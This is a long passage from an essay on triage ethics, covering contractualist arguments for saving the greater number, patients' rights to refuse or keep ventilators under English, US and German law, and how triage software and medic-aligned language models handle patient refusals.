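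Nyholm rejects both arguments because they start from what is in people's interests rather than from moral values. He thinks that after a fatal crash, people will want a moral principle that directly justifies what the car did.

The same calculation would also justify policies that most people would reject. If one of six people will be healthy and the other five will need organs, a rule of killing the healthy one again gives each person a 1 in 6 chance of death instead of 5 in 6. John Harris's *The Survival Lottery* (1975) defended a similar scheme, in which a computer would select healthy people at random to supply organs for the dying. Anyone who finds the scheme monstrous can still use the six-person argument for ventilators, but must first decide, on grounds other than the odds, which harms a rule may impose.

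### What people could rationally accept

Parfit (2002), in *What We Could Rationally Will*, proposed a test of consent that works even when everyone knows their place. He first rejected the Veto Principle, on which it is wrong to treat people in any way to which they do not consent, or would not if asked. In his Earthquake case, you and a stranger called Black are stuck in slowly collapsing wreckage, and rescuers can save either Black's life or your leg. Parfit thought they could rightly save Black without your consent. When an act affects several people, there may also be no option that all of them would accept, and the Veto Principle would then make every option wrong. (The veto rule is narrower, since it covers only specified kinds of harm.)

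He replaced it with the Rational Consent Principle, under which it is wrong to treat people in ways they could not rationally consent to if they knew the relevant facts. Parfit thought people have strong reasons to care about their own well-being, but also reasons to care as much about other people's. You could therefore rationally choose to save either your leg or Black's life. If Black is young and can expect a good life, she could not rationally choose to die to save your leg. Saving her is the only option you could both rationally accept, so the rescuers ought to do it.

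By the same reasoning, one person could rationally give up his place in a rescue so that five others live, though he could also rationally refuse. None of the five could rationally choose to die with the other four to save one stranger, since that would be worse both for themselves and overall. Saving the five is therefore the only option that all six could rationally accept.

This test does not protect the young man in Transplant very well, because he too could rationally give his life for five strangers. But Parfit did not make it his only test. He separately asked when it is wrong to treat someone merely as a means.

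### Judging each person's prospects beforehand

Scanlon's contractualism is a third way to look for agreement. On this view, an act is right if it is allowed by a principle that no individual could reasonably reject. Each person objects only on her own behalf, so objections do not add up across people. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) develops an ex ante version, which measures each person's objection by her prospects before the outcome is known. Frick's aim, in the words of his subtitle, is to show "how to count the numbers without aggregating".

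Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains the view through Frick's example of a virus that will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines:

- The first saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
- The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death.
- The third fully protects 999,000 children and does nothing for 1,000 others, whom doctors can already identify by their genes.

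About 1,000 children die under the second vaccine, and exactly 1,000 under the third. Someone who looks at outcomes would choose the first, because a dead child has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. Frick would choose the second. If life with a paralysed leg is worth 8 on a scale where full health is 10 and death is 0, each child's expected value is 8 under the first vaccine and 9.99 under the second. A doctor could tell every family, including the bereaved ones, that the second vaccine was in their child's best interest at the time, but she could not say the same of the third vaccine to the families of the 1,000 children it was always going to fail.

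In the six-person example, each person's objection to saving the five is one-sixth as strong as an objection to certain death, while their objection to saving the one is five-sixths as strong. Comparing these objections favors saving the five without adding one person's claim to another's.

### People who already know their place, or face different odds

A patient whose chronic illness puts her last in every ranking of survival chances is much like the children whom the third vaccine does not protect. She knows before the hospital adopts the rule that she will go without treatment in any severe shortage. A lottery would give her some chance of treatment, so self-interest gives her no reason to agree to the rule.

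Someone who walks everywhere and never rides in a car has a weaker version of this complaint. A rule of saving the greater number helps her when she is crossing the road in a group, but she is never one of several passengers saved when a car swerves into a lone pedestrian. Kauppinen would protect her more. He thinks designers should by default put the higher chance of harm on the car's user rather than on an innocent outsider, because the user chooses to engage in a risky activity.

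A defender of the veil can tell the patient to set aside her illness, just as a judge sets aside a friendship with the defendant. That may be a good argument for impartiality, but it no longer shows that the rule is in her interest. It therefore lacks the appeal to self-interest that made the six-person example persuasive to people who care only about themselves.

Let *p* be a person's chance of being the one rather than one of the five. She dies with probability *p* if the rescuers save the five, and with probability 1 − *p* if they save the one. She therefore has reason to prefer saving the five only if *p* is below one half. A cyclist who nearly always rides alone might have a *p* of 0.7, which would give her a 70% chance of dying if the rescuers save the five and a 30% chance if they save the one. The six can have somewhat different risks and still all have reason to agree to saving the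 five, but the argument fails for anyone like this cyclist.

John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, examines a similar conflict in public health between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. He argues that ex ante contractualism fits many, but perhaps not all, intuitions about such cases.

Scharding (2021), in *Contractualism and risk preferences*, also objects that some people could reasonably reject a shared limit on risk, because people differ in how much risk they are willing to take. This is a problem for the vaccines, where a cautious parent might accept a paralysed leg to rule out a small chance of death. It matters less to the six, who will either live or die, because a 1 in 6 chance of dying is better than 5 in 6 however cautious they are.

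### Refusing after the fact

Suppose the six say nothing beforehand, and the one then discovers where she is and refuses to be left. She may point out that although the rule was in her interest yesterday, following it now would kill her.

If such refusals always prevailed, the rescuers would in effect save the one every time, and each of the six would have had a 5 in 6 chance of dying from the start. Before the disaster, everyone therefore has reason to want a rule that nobody can later escape by refusing. Parfit allows for this by asking what people could rationally have agreed to *in advance and without the right to withdraw*. In Earthquake, you might sensibly tell the rescuers to continue saving Black even if you later change your mind, because stopping halfway could be dangerous.

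Parfit did not think such consent would always be rational. He argued that losing a leg would not be much worse if you had changed your mind, whereas rape differs from consensual sex because the victim does not consent at the time. Taking a ventilator from a protesting patient is hard to place between these two cases. Her refusal does not change the medical loss, but staff may have to use force on a frightened person. Parfit also thought you could rationally refuse to bind yourself, or agree only on condition that you may change your mind. Even if binding consent would have been reasonable, a hospital cannot infer that a patient gave it.

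### Can an imaginary agreement bind anyone?

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the general objection in *The Original Position* (1973), an essay on Rawls. He wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose someone would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday but learns on Tuesday that it is valuable. A court cannot make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have agreed on Monday. The one who refuses to be left behind can likewise argue that she is not bound by the value she would have put on her life before she knew her place.

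Hypothetical consent seems to matter in some cases. Surgeons operate on unconscious patients who would agree if they could. In Parfit's example, someone lies to you about whether a man is a murderer because the man would kill you if you knew the truth. But in these cases the person whose consent is missing benefits, while in triage and crashes that person dies.

The best reply to Dworkin is that the imaginary agreement is meant as a test of fairness, not as a promise. If everyone would have chosen a rule before knowing whom it would favour, nobody has rigged it, and this is a reason to apply it to people who never agreed to it. Dworkin himself allowed that a hypothetical agreement can draw attention to independent reasons for thinking a rule fair.

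This reply raises the question of whether the agreement itself helps justify the act. *The Superfluity of Hypothetical Consent* (2010) raises it against a later version of Parfit's principle. If everyone could rationally consent to an act because it would benefit people most, then the benefit is the reason to do it, and the possible consent is only a sign of that reason. Counting both would count the same thing twice. A follower of Scanlon can answer that being able to justify an act to each person is part of what makes it right, perhaps because it shows respect for them. According to the post, this view is defensible, but Parfit's chapter contains no argument for it.

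Hypothetical agreement therefore supports a numbers rule in a weaker sense than real consent would. It can show that a rule does not favour anyone unfairly, but it does not cancel a claim the patient already has, the way her own waiver would.

### Identified and statistical victims

Ex ante reasoning also gives more weight to a known person in danger than to people who each face a small risk. In Frick's example, Jones, a miner, will die unless rescuers spend money that could instead make the mine safer. The safety work would cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 other miners, saving two lives on average. No other miner's claim to that reduction in risk is as strong as Jones's claim to escape certain death, and ex ante contractualists do not add claims together. Frick concludes that the rescuers should save Jones.

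Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler argued that the equal worth of all lives leaves no moral basis for putting money into treating people with AIDS ahead of preventing new infections. Frick disputed this in *Treatment versus prevention in the fight against HIV/AIDS*. His best point is that equal worth does not imply equal claims, since someone facing certain death stands to lose more than someone facing a small risk.

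Rüger answers that each miner's risk may be small, but if an accident happens, one miner suffers the whole death. He calculates a 60% chance that at least two miners would die without the safety work, and thinks an outcome-based contractualist should weigh that chance against Jones's death. Frick himself concedes the case for the safety work if there are 1,000 other miners and it would save twenty, counting the much greater loss of life as a separate consideration. Rüger finds this ad hoc, because a theory contributes little if its defenders adopt another theory's answer whenever its own looks wrong.

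Rüger's strongest case involves 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of which has weaker glass than the rest. A villain will kill them all unless you choose where he shoots. If he shoots at the weak box, the person inside will die. If he shoots at the other 25, the glass will deflect the bullets, but everyone inside will be slightly disfigured, leaving them with lives valued at 9.5 out of 10. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, any contractualist will spare her. Suppose instead that the boxes are opaque and no one knows who is in the weak one. Shooting at that box gives each hostage an expected value of 9.62, and shooting at the others gives 9.52, so an ex ante contractualist must let the unknown hostage die. Rüger sees no reason why making the glass opaque should change the decision.

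*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* avoids this problem by discounting a person's complaint only for objective risk, not for other people's ignorance. Somebody in the weak box is certain to die if the villain shoots at it, so her complaint keeps its full strength even though no one knows who she is. But this relies on a distinction between objective chance and ignorance, and Rüger doubts that objective chances exist. If they don't, the six-person example has a problem too, because one particular person among the six was always going to be the victim.

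Giving priority to identified people does not favor the ventilator patient over two others dying on the same ward, since doctors can identify all three. It could favor her if the hospital wanted to take away her ventilator and reserve it for patients who have not yet arrived.

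## What can a patient refuse when hospitals run short?

A hospital short of ventilators still needs a competent patient's consent to put her on one, but not to leave her without one. The difficult case is a patient already on a ventilator who refuses to give it up to someone with a better chance of survival.

### Indication, wishes and allocation

Doctors in intensive care should first ask whether a treatment is medically indicated, meaning it has a realistic chance of helping the patient, and then whether the patient wants it. If the treatment is scarce, they choose only among patients who meet both conditions. DIVI, the German association for intensive care, followed this order in the triage recommendations it published with other medical societies in 2020.

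The order matters because a patient who declines a ventilator, or whom a ventilator cannot help, does not lose her place to anyone. But in a shortage, doctors may be tempted to call a treatment futile when the real reason for stopping it is that someone else needs the bed. They then present a choice between patients to the family as a medical judgment, and no committee reviews it. One check is to ask whether the doctors would have treated the patient if the ward had been half empty.

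English law treats a patient's refusal of treatment differently from a demand for it. In *Ms B v An NHS Hospital Trust* (2002), a woman paralysed from the neck down asked her doctors to switch off her ventilator, and they refused. The High Court found that she was competent and that the hospital had been treating her unlawfully. She did not have to convince anyone that her decision was wise. During a shortage, doctors have even less reason to resist such a refusal, because it frees a ventilator for someone else.

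In *R (Burke) v General Medical Council* (2005), a man with a degenerative brain disease feared that doctors would one day stop feeding him through a tube. The Court of Appeal held that a patient's autonomy does not entitle him to insist on a particular treatment regardless of what it is. But the judges also thought that a hospital that admits a patient takes on a duty to keep him alive. A doctor who stopped life-prolonging treatment against a competent patient's wishes, intending to end the patient's life, would have no defence to a charge of murder.

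Nobody else needed Mr Burke's feeding tube, so the judgment does not settle what a hospital may do in a shortage. A doctor who moves a ventilator from one patient to another could say she intends to save the second patient, not to end the first one's life. She would still have to explain why she may move it despite the duty the hospital took on when it admitted the first patient.

### Resuscitation orders made without agreement

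A do-not-resuscitate order tells staff not to try to restart a patient's heart. Any competent patient can refuse resuscitation in advance, but doctors can also write the order if they judge that an attempt would fail. In *Tracey* (2014), the Court of Appeal held that English doctors must normally consult the patient first, unless the discussion would harm her. She cannot veto the order, but she can dispute the reasons for it and ask for a second opinion.

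In March 2020 the Washington Post reported that Northwestern Memorial Hospital in Chicago was discussing a do-not-resuscitate policy for all Covid-19 patients, whatever they or their families wanted. Resuscitation can expose a whole team to the virus, and infected staff cannot treat anyone else. This argument is based on the number of lives saved, and it applies whether or not resuscitation would work for a particular patient.

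England's Care Quality Commission, which inspects care services, asked care providers about these orders for *Protect, respect, connect* (2021). The providers reported that 508 of the 9,679 orders made since mid-March 2020, about 5%, had not been agreed with the patient, a relative or a carer. The true share may be higher, since the providers were reporting on themselves. Staff can also apply such an order beyond its wording, by treating it as a reason not to send someone to hospital at all.

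### Taking a ventilator back

*Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State* (Piscitello et al., 2020) found that most of the state guidelines it compared for adults, and 9 of 14 for children, discussed reallocation, which means taking a ventilator from one patient to give to another. Under New York's 2015 guidelines, doctors would reassess each patient after 48 hours and again after 120 hours, using a score for how well the organs are working. A patient who was not improving enough could lose the ventilator if someone with a better outlook was waiting.

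Suppose a patient on a ventilator has a 20% chance of surviving and will need it for another 20 days. A new arrival has a 70% chance and would need it for 10 days. Moving the ventilator to the new arrival raises the expected number of survivors from 0.2 to 0.7 and frees it 10 days sooner for a third patient.

Emanuel and colleagues (2020) defended such transfers of ventilators between patients in *Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in the Time of Covid-19*, and said hospitals should warn patients at admission that this could happen. If hospitals never move a ventilator, the machines go to whoever fell ill first or lived closest, and neither fact gives a person a stronger claim to live. Doctors also know more about a patient's chances after five days of treatment than they did when she arrived.

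Wilkinson and Savulescu also argued in *A costly separation between withdrawing and withholding treatment in intensive care* (2012) that doctors who find it much harder to stop a treatment than to withhold it will hesitate to start it when the outcome is uncertain. If withdrawal were banned, some patients who would have recovered with treatment might therefore never receive it.

Many ethicists hold that withdrawing a treatment is morally no different from withholding it. But doctors usually withdraw ventilation because the patient wants them to or because it has stopped helping. Truog, Mitchell and Daley (2020) pointed out in *The Toughest Triage* that neither reason applies when a hospital takes a ventilator from a patient who would otherwise have kept it and gives it to someone else. The equivalence means only that withdrawing a ventilator needs no better reason than withholding it, which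 leaves open whether a hospital may override a patient's refusal. A defender of the current patient could still argue that by admitting her, the hospital took on a duty it does not yet have to the new arrival.

A second objection is that reallocating ventilators could weaken patients' trust. Patients on a ward that does this know that each new admission could lead to their own death, and some people might stay away from hospital for that reason. Nobody has measured how many would, so it is hard to weigh this objection against the number of additional lives saved, which can be calculated. The objection is stronger if a hospital adopts the practice without warning than if it announces it beforehand.

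Disability groups object to scores that assume a healthy starting point, because these can make a person with a long-standing impairment look sicker than she is. They also object to fixed reassessment times, which disadvantage anyone who recovers slowly, even if she would eventually recover fully. Longer ventilator trials and individual assessment would reduce this bias, but patients would occupy ventilators for longer.

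A hospital could also require a larger gain for moving a ventilator than for assigning a free one. It might move one only if the new arrival's chance of survival is at least 40 percentage points higher than the current patient's, which is a penalty rule with *w* set at 0.4. In the example above, the gain is 50 points, so the hospital would move the ventilator. If the current patient's chance were 40%, she would keep it. The margin gives some weight to her existing treatment and protects her against small errors in prognosis, but a margin of 40 points is no easier to justify than one of 30.

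### People who bring their own ventilator

Some people with muscular dystrophy or spinal injuries use a ventilator every day at home. Under New York's guidelines, they could keep it at home or in a long-term care facility, but a hospital that admitted them would assess them like everyone else. A ventilator user who got pneumonia could therefore lose her own machine by going to the hospital, and she might reasonably decide not to go.

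In *Against Personal Ventilator Reallocation* (2021), Reynolds, Guidry-Grimes and Savin argued that hospitals should never take patients' personal ventilators. For someone who has depended on a ventilator for years, the machine is much like her own lungs, so taking it is closer to taking an organ than to reclaiming a bed. The argument that equipment is only on loan to patients fails here too, because the hospital never lent her the ventilator. Like David in Taurek's example, who owns the drug he needs, she refuses to give up something that is already hers.

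American regulators took her side. In 2020, after complaints from disability groups, the civil rights office of the US health department reached agreements with Tennessee and Utah, and both states added language telling hospitals not to reallocate a personal ventilator that a patient brings with her. The agreements do not give her priority for hospital equipment, so if her own machine is too weak to treat her pneumonia, she competes for a stronger one like anybody else. She keeps her own machine even if she doesn't get the stronger one.

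Piscitello and colleagues' count therefore describes guidelines as they stood in May 2020, and some have changed since. In 2024 the health department also issued a disability rule that barred hospitals from denying treatment because they judge a disabled person's life to be worth less. The rule did not forbid reallocation itself, and hospitals could still compare individual patients' chances of survival.

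### Germany bans reallocation and loses the ban

In March 2020 the German Ethics Council, which advises the government and parliament, distinguished between choosing who gets an available ventilator and stopping one patient's treatment to save another. It thought the law could not permit a doctor to save someone else by ending treatment that was still medically indicated, though a court might excuse a doctor who did so in good conscience. No German statute dealt with the question then, and hospitals had only recommendations from medical societies.

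People with severe disabilities complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that this left them unprotected. The Court agreed in an order of 16 December 2021. It found that the lack of any provision for fair treatment violated the constitutional ban on disadvantaging disabled people, according to Reuters' *German court rules that the disabled must get fair triage treatment* (2021). The Court told lawmakers to act rather than writing triage rules itself.

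Parliament added section 5c to the Infection Protection Act in December 2022, and the Library of Congress's article *Germany* summarizes its rules. Doctors could allocate intensive care only by a patient's current and short-term probability of survival, and could not consider disability, age or frailty. Two doctors with at least two years' experience in intensive care generally had to examine the patients independently and agree. Doctors could not include treatment capacity already given to a patient in any later comparison, which amounted to a ban on reallocation. The section applied only to shortages caused at least partly by a communicable disease.

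The ban protected a patient's place on a ventilator whether or not she had said anything, so an unconscious patient had the same protection as one who refused to give it up. A patient could still ask doctors to take her off the ventilator, and doctors could still end a treatment that no longer helped her.

Many doctors objected to the ban. *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* (2025), a press release from Bremen's medical chamber (Ärztekammer Bremen), says the chamber's board opposed the ban in November 2022, fearing it would severely limit doctors' ability to act. Fourteen doctors went to the Constitutional Court with the support of the Marburger Bund, a doctors' union.

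The Court ruled for the doctors on 23 September 2025 and published its order on 4 November. It rejected their complaint about freedom of conscience because they had described their work in general rather than specific treatment decisions. It accepted their complaint about occupational freedom, which Article 12 of the constitution protects. That freedom includes a doctor's choice of whether and how to treat a patient, and section 5c interfered with it.

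Such interference can be lawful only if a legislature with the necessary power enacts it. The federal parliament may pass measures against communicable diseases. In the Court's view, section 5c dealt with the consequences of a pandemic rather than fighting a disease, and no other federal power covered it. The Court therefore declared the section incompatible with Article 12(1) and void, according to the official notice in the federal law gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt, *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*, 2025). Two of the eight judges dissented. The ruling applies retroactively, so the ban counts as never having been in force, according to the Library of Congress.

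The Court found that parliament lacked the power to enact section 5c, so it did not examine what the section required. It did not decide whether a legislature may or must ban reallocation, or whether doctors may move a ventilator when no statute mentions it. It also did not say whether a doctor may ever let one patient die because two others would live. The Bremen chamber welcomed the result but regretted that the Court left these questions open.

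The ruling did not give doctors clear permission either. Heuking's *Federal Constitutional Court overturns triage regulation of the Infection Protection Act* (2025), a law firm's briefing, links the ruling to the risk of criminal liability. Section 5c no longer binds doctors, but the ordinary law of homicide still does. A doctor who disconnects a patient against her will would have to rely on a defence that German courts have not tested in a pandemic.

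### What should replace section 5c?

The Court's 2021 order still stands, so some legislature has to protect disabled patients. The Deutscher Behindertenrat, an umbrella body of disability associations, set out its demands in April 2026 in its *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts (BVerfG)*. It wants every state to keep the ban on reallocating any treatment that is still medically worthwhile. It also wants hospitals to appoint a trained representative for disabled patients in triage decisions, and to record in writing the facts and assumptions behind each decision.

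One of the Deutscher Behindertenrat's demands goes further than section 5c did. If several patients have a real chance of surviving intensive care, it thinks doctors should not compare those chances at all, because doing so could lead to discrimination. Its paper does not propose another way to choose, but one option is to toss a coin. Suppose 100 hospitals each have one free ventilator and two patients, one with an 80% chance of survival and the other with 30%. About 80 people survive if every hospital picks the patient with the better chance, and about 55 survive if every hospital tosses a coin. Comparing chances saves fewer than 80 if doctors systematically misjudge disabled patients, but their errors would have to be very large to eliminate the whole difference.

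Progress in the states has been slow. In January 2022, Berlin's government told Sven Rissmann, a member of the city's parliament, that only the federal government could propose a triage law. He asked again after the 2025 ruling, in *Gesetzentwurf zur sogenannten Triage* (2025), and was told that Berlin would now work with the other states on a common rule. In a fuller reply in December, to Wahlen's *Triage-Regelungen des Infektionsschutzgesetzes für verfassungswidrig erklärt* (2025), Berlin's government said that all 16 states should have the same requirements but gave no draft or timetable.

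Bremen's opposition Christian Democrats called for a state law and an interim rule in a January 2026 motion, *Menschenwürde garantieren* (Bremische Bürgerschaft, 2026). The motion covered disability, age and chronic illness but did not mention reallocation.

In June, the state health ministers agreed without a dissenting vote that Germany needs a statute to protect disabled people and give doctors legal certainty, according to the minutes of their meeting (Gesundheitsministerkonferenz, *Öffentliche Ergebnisniederschrift*, 2026). They decided to commission a legal opinion that would determine whether the states can pass the statute or whether it has to be a federal law, and suggest wording for it. Nine months after the Court voided section 5c, the ministers had not agreed on who should replace it or on whether a patient should be able to keep her ventilator.

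### Agreeing to a trial period

Hospitals can reduce disputes over withdrawing treatment by discussing withdrawal before treatment begins. In a time-limited trial, doctors and the patient or her surrogate agree to try a treatment for a set period. They also agree on what would count as improvement and what they will do if the patient doesn't improve. *Time-Limited Trials Near the End of Life* (Quill and Holloway, 2011) describes the method as a way to deal with uncertainty about whether treatment will help, not as a response to shortages.

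*Evaluation of Time-Limited Trials Among Critically Ill Patients With Advanced Medical Illnesses* (Chang et al., 2021) tested the approach by training intensive-care staff at three public hospitals in Los Angeles and comparing 113 patients treated before the training with 96 treated after it. The share of cases with a formal family meeting rose from 60% to 96%. The median stay in intensive care fell from 8.7 days to 7.4, while the share of patients who died in hospital stayed at 58%.

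If that result holds elsewhere, hospitals could free some beds without overriding anyone's wishes. But the study was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the three hospitals could explain the result. The trials were also about what each patient would want for herself, and the study does not show what happens when the trial period ends and a patient wants to continue because she is still improving.

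To cover shortages, the hospital would have to add a harsher condition, that it may give the ventilator to someone else whose chances are much better. A patient who accepts this gives up in advance any claim to keep the machine. She may have little real choice, since the alternative is to go without. But consent can be valid even when the choice is hard, and most people who agree to emergency surgery have no good alternative either.

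Her entitlement before the hospital made its offer matters more. If the hospital owed her only a fair chance at a ventilator, it may attach a condition that applies to everybody. But if it owed her treatment for as long as she could benefit, it is using her need to make her give up something it already owes her. Such a condition would have been pointless in Germany while section 5c was in force, because the ban applied regardless of what a patient had signed.

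Many patients arrive too breathless or confused to consider such an agreement, whose terms could lead to their death a week later. A surrogate who signs for them can report what they would want but cannot make the sacrifice on their behalf. A hospital that has only told patients about its policy should not record that they consented to it.

### Giving up a place

A competent patient can also give up her ventilator for somebody else under the ordinary right to refuse treatment. That right covers her own body but not the hospital's machine, so she cannot choose who gets it next. If she would give it up only for the young father in the next bed, the hospital should tell her that he might not be next in line.

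Old and disabled patients might feel pressured to volunteer. In March 2020 a doctors' surgery in Maesteg, in south Wales, sent some seriously ill patients a letter recommending that they complete a do-not-resuscitate form. It listed as one benefit that scarce ambulances could go to young, fit people with a better chance. The local health board later apologised. The patients' own doctors had told them, without any threat, that others deserved help more, and it would be hard to call a form signed in reply fully voluntary.

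Under Utah's 2020 agreement with the health department, hospitals there may not make an advance directive a condition of receiving care or impose blanket do-not-resuscitate policies to save resources. The department's 2024 rule also prohibits hospitals from discriminating against disabled people when seeking consent to withhold or withdraw treatment. Asking only disabled patients whether they would give up a ventilator would be hard to defend under that rule.

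If a hospital decides never to raise the subject, a patient who would gladly give up her place may not know that she can, and two people could die as a result. When there is no shortage, a family doctor could ask every adult whether they would give up their place in one, as part of a general conversation about future care. Someone with no stake in who gets the bed could check the answer again in hospital, and the patient should be able to change her mind for as long as she is competent.

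Even then, the volunteers would not be representative of all patients, because people who have been told for years that they are a burden are more likely to offer. Each offer might be sincere and informed, but the deaths would still fall mostly on the groups that triage law is supposed to protect. A hospital can accept individual waivers despite this, but it should not count on them when it plans how many ventilators to buy.

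## How could a triage system take refusal into account?

Triage software calculates with chances of survival, so a designer who wants it to respect refusals has to decide where in the calculation to account for them, and what to assume about patients who cannot speak. This problem does not arise with most current tools, because they only predict how ill a patient is, and staff then choose whom to treat.

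### What triage software predicts

Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI and remote triage in emergency care. Four tested how well AI models predicted which adults would need critical care or get worse, with a combined AUC of 0.874. This means that a randomly chosen patient who had either outcome would get a higher risk score than one who had neither about 87% of the time. Other models predicted hospital admission. The review's abstract mentions no tool that takes a patient's wishes as an input, though that does not rule one out.

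AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. Halving every predicted risk of death would leave the AUC unchanged, but a hospital that added up the resulting survival chances would get the wrong totals. To compare one patient with two, the hospital needs a calibrated model, in which about 60% of the patients with a predicted 60% chance of survival do survive. Ashour and El-Banna list poor reporting of calibration and too little testing on outside data among the main weaknesses of the prediction studies.

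Even with perfect predictions, hospitals would still have to decide whom to treat. Ashour and El-Banna project that AI triage could miss 12 to 38 fewer critical illnesses per 10,000 emergency visits but raise 45 to 120 more false alarms. Someone has to judge whether catching those illnesses justifies the extra false alarms. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) therefore argues that triage is a decision problem and not just a prediction problem. A language model's recommendations imply some trade-off between the two kinds of error even if nobody tells it how bad each one is. Similarly, if software ranks patients by predicted survival and has no field for a refusal, the hospital is using the numbers rule even if nobody chose it.

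### One ventilator and three patients

Suppose A is on a hospital's last ventilator. She has a 0.6 chance of survival if she keeps it and no chance if she loses it. B and C could use it in turn, which would give each of them a 0.7 chance instead of 0.1.

- If A keeps the ventilator, the expected number of survivors is 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.8.
- If the hospital reallocates it, the expected number is 0 + 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4.

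The numbers rule reallocates the ventilator whatever A wants. A veto rule that covers the withdrawal of life support leaves the ventilator with her if she refuses to give it up. The penalty rule subtracts *w* from the 1.4, so it reallocates the ventilator only if *w* is below 0.6.

Now suppose B refuses all treatment and will die without it. This refusal only changes what the hospital can achieve with the ventilator. The total is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 whether A keeps the ventilator or C gets it, so any penalty, however small, leaves it with A. If B refuses only the ventilator and still has a 0.1 chance with other care, both totals are 0.8 and A still keeps it.

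| What the patients have said | Numbers rule | Veto rule | Penalty rule, *w* = 0.4 | Penalty rule, *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A refuses to give up the ventilator | Reallocate | A keeps it | Reallocate | A keeps it |
| A has said nothing | Reallocate | Reallocate | Reallocate | Reallocate |
| A waives her place | Reallocate | Reallocate | Reallocate | Reallocate |
| A refuses, and B refuses all treatment | Tie | A keeps it | A keeps it | A keeps it |

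If A has said nothing, she loses the ventilator under every rule, because silence is not a refusal. This is a serious problem in intensive care, where doctors sedate many patients on ventilators. Alert patients who want to live have good reason to refuse, so a veto that requires an explicit refusal would protect nearly everyone who can speak or who wrote down a refusal in time. The hospital would take ventilators mainly from people who could do neither.

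The hospital could instead treat silence as a refusal and take ventilators only from patients who have waived the right to keep them. Sedated patients would then be as safe as they were under Germany's former ban on reallocation, but the hospital would fail to save most of the people whom reallocation could save.

The penalty rule is also sensitive to errors in prediction. With *w* at 0.55, the hospital reallocates the ventilator because the predicted gain is 0.6. But if A's true chance of survival is 0.7, the gain is only 0.5, which is below *w*, and she should have kept the ventilator. If the software instead overrates B's and C's chances with the ventilator by 0.1 each, the errors add up and the true gain is 0.4. Poor calibration might lead to more wrong decisions than the choice between 0.5 and 0.6 for *w*.

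### Software that copies a medic's priorities

Some researchers want triage software to make the choice itself, in the way a particular medic would. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funds this work through its In the Moment programme. According to DARPA's *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions*, the programme's hypothesis is that people will delegate hard decisions more readily to software that they can align with a particular human. Researchers describe that human by "key decision-making attributes", which are traits other than competence that shape an expert's choice when experts disagree. DARPA has no fixed list of these attributes.

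*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) presents the Medical Triage Alignment dataset, which has 62 scenarios covering six attributes.

| Attribute | What someone high in it tends to do | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | Follow the rule even when an exception seems sensible | 3 |
| Fairness | Treat people alike, whatever their group, identity or past actions | 6 |
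| Risk aversion | Prefer a more certain outcome, even if it is worse on average | 8 |
| Continuing care | Keep treating current patients instead of switching to new ones | 12 |
| Moral desert | Favour patients with more moral merit | 12 |
| Utilitarianism | Try to save the most people | 21 |

Each answer in a scenario has a label, such as "high continuing care" or "low continuing care". The researchers tell a language model to decide as someone high or low in an attribute would. The model scores 1 if it picks an answer with the matching label and 0 otherwise. The researchers then average the scores within each attribute and across all six attributes. An answer that scores 1 under one instruction scores 0 under the opposite instruction, so the score measures how well the model follows the instruction, not whether its decision is good.

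The best model in the study, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, matched high targets 49% of the time without instructions and 80% with them. Hu and colleagues raised this to 83% by also sampling answers under the opposite instructions and counting those answers as votes against the options they favoured. In *ALIGN*, Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on the same dataset, and simple instructions raised average accuracy from about 50% to between 66% and 75%. In one of their scenarios, a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop him. A model without a profile treated the thief first because his injuries were worse, but the same model treated the other person first when set to high moral desert.

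None of the six attributes represents a patient's refusal, though continuing care comes closest. In one scenario, an ambulance crew has already loaded a patient when they learn that he is an armed robber and that the shop clerk he shot is inside, in equally serious condition. The ambulance has room for only one of them. Llama 2, set to high continuing care, chose to transport the robber. The scenario does not include either man's wishes.

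A model with this profile would tend to leave the ventilator with A even if she had offered to give it up, and a model set to high utilitarianism would tend to take it even if she had refused. Since the labels cover only the six attributes, a model would not score higher for respecting a refusal, even in a scenario that mentioned one.

Later work in the programme has tested whether medics trust software that shares their priorities. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report results from 64 military medical staff. The researchers measured four attributes:

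- how much someone favours patients who are not to blame for what happened
- how much they favour their own unit
- how far they put their own safety first
- whether they would search for more casualties or stay with the current ones

Participants trusted software more when its decisions were closer to their own, but the correlation was modest (about 0.2). When those willing to delegate had to choose between software matched to them and an unmatched version, they chose the matched one 85% of the time.

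The British trials took place in Colchester and at Brize Norton in October 2025. According to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, an account by the UK's defence research laboratory, Dstl, medics worked through simulated mass-casualty scenarios on a desktop and in virtual reality. They then reviewed the decisions of a supposed lead medic and said whether they would delegate decisions to that medic. The organisers told them only afterwards that the lead medic was software, set either to match or to clash with their priorities. The four factors in the trials were the patient's merit, likely quality of life, likely length of life, and military affiliation. The patient's wishes were not a factor. Dstl's account gives no results.

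All this work aligns software with the clinician, who may disagree with the patient. If a medic would always move a ventilator for a gain of 0.6 lives, software that copies the medic's decisions perfectly will take it from A over her objection. The medic may be right, but the medic's trust in the software doesn't show that A has agreed.

*Position* (Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 150 Americans in which more than half said that being able to adjust the AI's reasoning was essential or very desirable in kidney allocation and self-driving cars. Respondents imagined themselves using the AI, but most people affected by it in triage are patients. McVay and colleagues list "patient advocate decision support" as a possible future use. If A had such an advocate, B and C would need advocates too, or the software would favour whichever patient it represented.

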